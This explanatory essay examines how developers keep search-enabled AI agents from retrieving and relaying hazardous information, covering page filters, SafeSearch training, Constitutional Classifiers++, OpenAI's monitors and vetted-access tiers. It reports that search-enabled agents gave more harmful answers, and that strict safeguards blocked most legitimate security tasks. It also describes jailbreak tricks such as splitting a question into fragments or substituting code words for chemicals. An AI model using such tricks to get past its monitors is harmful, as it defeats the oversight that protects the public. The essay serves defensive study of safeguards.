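DeepResearchGuard is better suited to protecting users from bad sources than to protecting the public from malicious users. Its page guard scores each source for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, so a recent advisory from a software maker would probably score very high. Pages flagged as malicious get the lowest score, but the model that writes the report still receives them. When a guard has low confidence in a decision, it prompts the user to confirm or change it, so a criminal could mark the content as safe.

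A check on the whole prompt can catch a request and a page that are each harmless alone but harmful together. However, the check runs before the model adds anything from its stored knowledge, and in the AgentREVEAL tests it often failed when a user asked only for a summary.

Checking the answer can catch a dangerous fact whether it came from the model's weights, a search tool or something the user pasted in. But users can ask the model to disguise its answer, and an agent can do harm before it answers. If an agent runs an exploit in its third step, a check on its final report comes too late, so the developer also has to check its actions along the way.

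### Rare pages and repeated facts

Because hazardous pages are rare, most of the pages that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. In a hypothetical index of a million pages, 100 of them hazardous, a filter that catches 95 percent of hazardous pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would block 95 hazardous pages and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
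| 100 hazardous pages | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless pages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked pages is hazardous (95 out of 10,094). For half of them to be hazardous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Most of the harmless pages blocked would probably be about medicine, chemistry or computer security, so the errors would mainly affect people who work in those fields.

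The five pages that get through matter more than their number suggests, because the same fact often appears in several places. If a fact is on ten pages and the filter misses each one with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, the filter would have to catch 99.5 percent of hazardous pages.

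The filter's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the ten pages are exact copies, the filter will catch them all or miss them all, and the chance of a miss stays at 5 percent. Translations, summaries and news reports differ more, so the filter's errors on them should be closer to independent. An agent that rewrites its query after each failure will work through more of the ten pages than a person who reads only the first result.

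### Training the agent to search safely

Instead of adding a filter, a developer can train the agent itself to avoid dangerous searches. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, did this with two small open-weight models, the versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the scores they receive. The training mixed about 79,000 quiz questions with 12,000 harmful requests. For a quiz question, the agent earned a point by answering correctly. For a harmful request, its score was proportional to

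a + 0.01 × Σ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ vₜ

where a is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The second part scores the searches: vₜ is +1 if query number t is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. A safe and helpful answer might explain the law or suggest a legal alternative.

The table shows how often the larger model gave harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests. The last column is the simple average of the model's accuracy on three sets of quiz questions. Query blocking and page filtering were simple filters that the researchers added to the agent trained only for accuracy.

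| System | Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 30.6% |
| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 34.8% |
| Agent trained only for accuracy | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with query blocking | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 44.6% |
| The same, with page filtering | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 44.2% |
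| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 45.2% |

Neither simple filter helped much. Even when the agent received only safe pages, it could give a harmful answer, as other models did in the studies of weakened refusals. SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by 93 to 99 percent compared with the agent trained only for accuracy, without lowering quiz accuracy. For the smaller model, the reduction was only 45 to 76 percent.

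Much of the improvement came with a large drop in searching. The agent trained only for accuracy searched on 68.6 percent of the StrongREJECT requests, while the SafeSearch agent searched on 4.9 percent. Without the score for queries, harmful answers rose to between 3.6 and 8.9 percent. When Zhan and colleagues also removed the reward for helpfulness, harmful answers fell back to 3 percent or less, but the safe answers became much less helpful. Penalising unsafe answers is therefore enough to make this agent safe, and the score for queries mainly helps it stay useful while being safe.

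These results are probably optimistic. The model that judged safety in the tests also supplied the training scores, and the WildTeaming requests came from the same collection as the harmful requests used in training. The search tool covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, made years before either model was released. The study therefore shows that training can repair refusals that search has weakened, but it does not test an agent that finds dangerous facts newer than its training cutoff.

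### Judging the answer with its context

Anthropic's main filter focuses on the conversation rather than the search. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to allow and what to block. The earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways to evade it. An attacker could scatter a question in harmless fragments through a long text for the model to reassemble, or have the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words.

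These tricks also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, two such attacks lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent and 49 percent, respectively. The difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

The new system evaluates each part of an answer together with everything that came before it. "Food flavouring" looks harmless on its own, but the classifier can recognise it as a code word if an earlier message defined it as one. Processing every exchange twice takes a lot of computation, so the system works in stages.

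1. A simple probe reads the activations that the model has already produced while writing. It gives each point in the text a probability of harm, σ(w·x + b), where x stands for the activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it.
2. If the result passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. This happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic.
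3. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get four versions of the system to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

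| System | Computing cost, relative to earlier version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on all eight questions. That is a good result, but the small numbers make comparisons uncertain. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. Experts outside the main testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version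 with two classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

The small amount of extra computing is more certain. Anthropic puts it at about 1 percent on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 percent for the first published version. The company also says that the refusal rate for harmless queries fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Measured from the 0.073 percent in the table, the fall is only about a third.

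The approach fits retrieval well in principle, because a fetched page is more context for judging the answer. But the red-teaming measured how well people could extract answers to eight fixed questions, and didn't test how the classifiers handle long web pages. When the researchers compared probes with classifiers on recorded attacks, they cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which a browsing agent can exceed with a few documents. Weapons of mass destruction are also a narrow subject with few legitimate requests for the most dangerous details. Separating legitimate requests from harmful ones is much harder for new software flaws, because defenders ask for nearly everything that attackers want.

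### What OpenAI blocks in its browsing products

OpenAI's browsing products use filters at several points. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) warned that web search might let a model give more detailed dangerous advice. One outside tester used the tool to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more such requests and began monitoring for abuse. It also added a system-level blocklist to help protect personal data.

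Some restrictions on browsing are meant to protect users' data rather than block dangerous information. Deep research could not open arbitrary web addresses, because a malicious page might otherwise trick it into opening an address that contained a user's secrets and so sending them to an attacker. For the same reason, OpenAI later limited automatic fetching to addresses that an independent web crawler had already recorded. This might delay access to a page until the crawler finds it, but it does not keep dangerous public pages out.

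When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it blocked the agent from certain unnamed websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. A two-stage monitor scanned user messages, calls to external tools and final answers for biological threats. The first stage identified 96 percent of conversations about biology. The second stage, a reasoning model, caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a test set, and 64.7 percent of its flags were correct. OpenAI chose difficult examples for this set, including attacks that had beaten an earlier version, so the monitor should do better on ordinary traffic.

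GPT-6 Astra has a similar monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also reads the model's activations and pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second system checks it. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more.

SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology requests that models should either refuse or answer. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent for Sol.

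### Filtering before training or after

A training-data filter and a retrieval filter may use the same kind of classifier, but a missed document matters more in retrieval. Models learn particular facts mainly from repetition, so a training filter can miss a few copies and still work. A retrieval filter can fail by missing a single page, because one page in the prompt is enough to give the model the information.

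False alarms, however, are easier to correct in a retrieval filter than in a training filter. If a retrieval filter wrongly blocks a paper, it annoys a user, but the developer can fix the error the same afternoon. A paper wrongly dropped from the training data leaves the model slightly less knowledgeable until the developer trains another one. Only a retrieval filter can respond to a fact published this week, or treat a hospital laboratory differently from an anonymous account.

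Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and helped lead the Constitutional Classifiers++ study, has explained why the company judged training-data filtering a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if the model lacks the knowledge. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about these weapons, the model's abilities changed relatively little. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and an effective version would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the model became far less useful to scientists.

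Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic also tried filtering for this, but it did not provide enough assurance against misuse. Wei preferred classifiers because the company can adapt them to other threats and update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. He acknowledged that the balance might be different for subjects with few legitimate uses.

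Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtered training data, welcomed the account but asked for the evidence behind it. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filters were, and how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In his group's work, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge, so if Anthropic had simply deleted text, it might have overestimated how much harmless knowledge models lose through filtering.

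These are fair objections, especially since Anthropic had presented filtering more favourably in its published experiment. But they apply mainly to Wei's claims about cost and precision. His point about tools has better support, including the open-book test by O'Brien's own group.

A reader of the exchange went further, arguing that even if a perfect training filter left a model knowing nothing dangerous, the model could still find the material through search and reason about it. The developer would therefore have to train the model not to do so or monitor its use. If either method worked, it would also stop the model from revealing dangerous knowledge in its weights, so the training filter would be redundant.

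The argument holds only if the monitoring is close to perfect. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful exchanges. A model with the knowledge in its weights helps in all of those cases. A filtered model also needs a page with the missing fact, and in the earlier example at least one such page gets past the page filter about 40 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the filtered model helps in

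0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

or 2 percent of cases instead of 5. The training filter is useful here, but only against people who depend on the model to find the page. Someone who pastes it in raises the figure back to 5 percent.

### When the user controls the search

The redundancy argument also depends on the developer running the monitor. O'Brien's strongest reply to Wei was about open-weight models. With these, the user's own software handles the query, the prompt and the answer, so it can leave out any filter. SafeSearch's protection is in the weights, so it would remain after a download, but further training can usually remove learned refusals quickly.

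A search company could still refuse some queries, but a query from a private agent looks much like one from a person, and the company cannot see the rest of the conversation. The user can switch to another search engine or have the agent open websites directly, as GLM 5.3 could with Mozilla's public code. A user who has already downloaded a collection of papers does not need the internet.

O'Brien considers training-data filtering important for open-weight models because its effects remain after a model is downloaded, but he does not think it is enough. In late 2026 he wrote that his group's paper may have been too optimistic. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it in the prompt, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

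He also withdrew the footnote in which he argued that a model adds little for someone who can already search. He now thinks he based it too much on the chatbots of mid-2025. He knows how to program, but agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously.

### Restricting the source

If a dangerous document is not public, neither an open-weight model nor its user can easily retrieve it. Restricting access at the source therefore works whichever model someone uses, and it also keeps the document out of future training data.

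Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose such restrictions for biology. Their framework sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with stricter access controls at each level. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), recommends that governments and research funders restrict only a narrow set of data and review the restrictions regularly. It argues that open access has served science well and should remain the rule almost everywhere.

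These proposals mainly concern the data used to train specialised biological models, such as genetic sequences and measurements of what those sequences do. They would not remove old textbooks and papers from the web. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web. Source restrictions are therefore most useful for results not yet published, which a training cutoff also keeps out of a model's stored knowledge. A cutoff does this only until the next model is trained, while a restriction can last as long as its administrators keep the data secure.

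Secrecy also has drawbacks in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection to the five levels. Vaccine developers started work within days of the coronavirus genome's publication in January 2020. An access control system would have had only hours to first classify the genome and then check each laboratory's credentials.

For software flaws, the equivalent would be for a search tool to hold back new advisories and patches for, say, 30 days, so that users had time to install the fixes. The benefit would probably be limited. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's data, attackers first used only 75 in the month after publication, so even a delay that prevented all of those attacks would have affected only 15 percent of the flaws. In practice it would have prevented far fewer attacks, because attackers could read the advisories directly. Defenders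 who relied on the same search tool would also have learned of the flaws a month late.

The existing practice of keeping an open-source flaw secret until its patch is ready also seems incompatible with the speed at which AI now turns issues into exploits, according to a remark by Willison that Schneier quotes. Some open-source developers already treat any flaw found with a language model as public, because someone else who asks a similar question will probably find it too. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports advice to shorten the period of secrecy, with software makers fixing flaws immediately and users installing the fixes immediately. That is the better response when attackers can find the flaw themselves, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

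### Wider access for vetted users

Every filter strict enough to matter also blocks some legitimate work, and this effect is easiest to measure in software security. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that defenders need done, both with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted security professionals.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
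| Test a system's defences by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is one of the most capable models in the world at both tasks, but under standard access it is almost useless for either. Vetted users get back most of that ability, but not all. Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced and less restricted requests, even with Daybreak Blue.

Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Those who want Daybreak Blue must also turn on extra account security, which makes it harder for a criminal to use a stolen account. OpenAI runs a similar programme for life-science organisations. In both programmes, it still monitors conversations and blocks the most dangerous requests.

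*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had proposed this arrangement for security researchers. Most users would have a model that blocks requests for exploits. Researchers in universities or in programmes that pay for reported flaws could request exploits after an identity check, and the developer would keep more detailed logs of what they did.

For biology, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on how risky a tool is and how well its operator can verify that a user is legitimate. *BioTIER* combines vetting users with filtering training data. It recommends removing the most strictly controlled material from training data and refusing it to everyone except researchers who test whether the filter worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a second category, and everyone could access the rest. *BioTIER* notes that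 other fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI and biosecurity.

These tiers could apply to documents as well as models. O'Brien and colleagues mention that researchers must already apply for access to one collection of sensitive biology texts used in unlearning research. A developer could let a model search such a collection only when the user is a vetted scientist.

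In his reply to Wei, O'Brien suggested another arrangement, in which a developer trains one model on filtered data, which he expects would be enough for more than 99 percent of users. The developer then trains a copy further on the removed material and offers it only to registered users such as biologists. This avoids a full training run for each version, and someone who jailbreaks the public model gains little from its weights. But the public model could still read whatever its users retrieved, so the developer would need to filter its searches too. Anyone who stole the second model's weights would also get the knowledge missing from the first.
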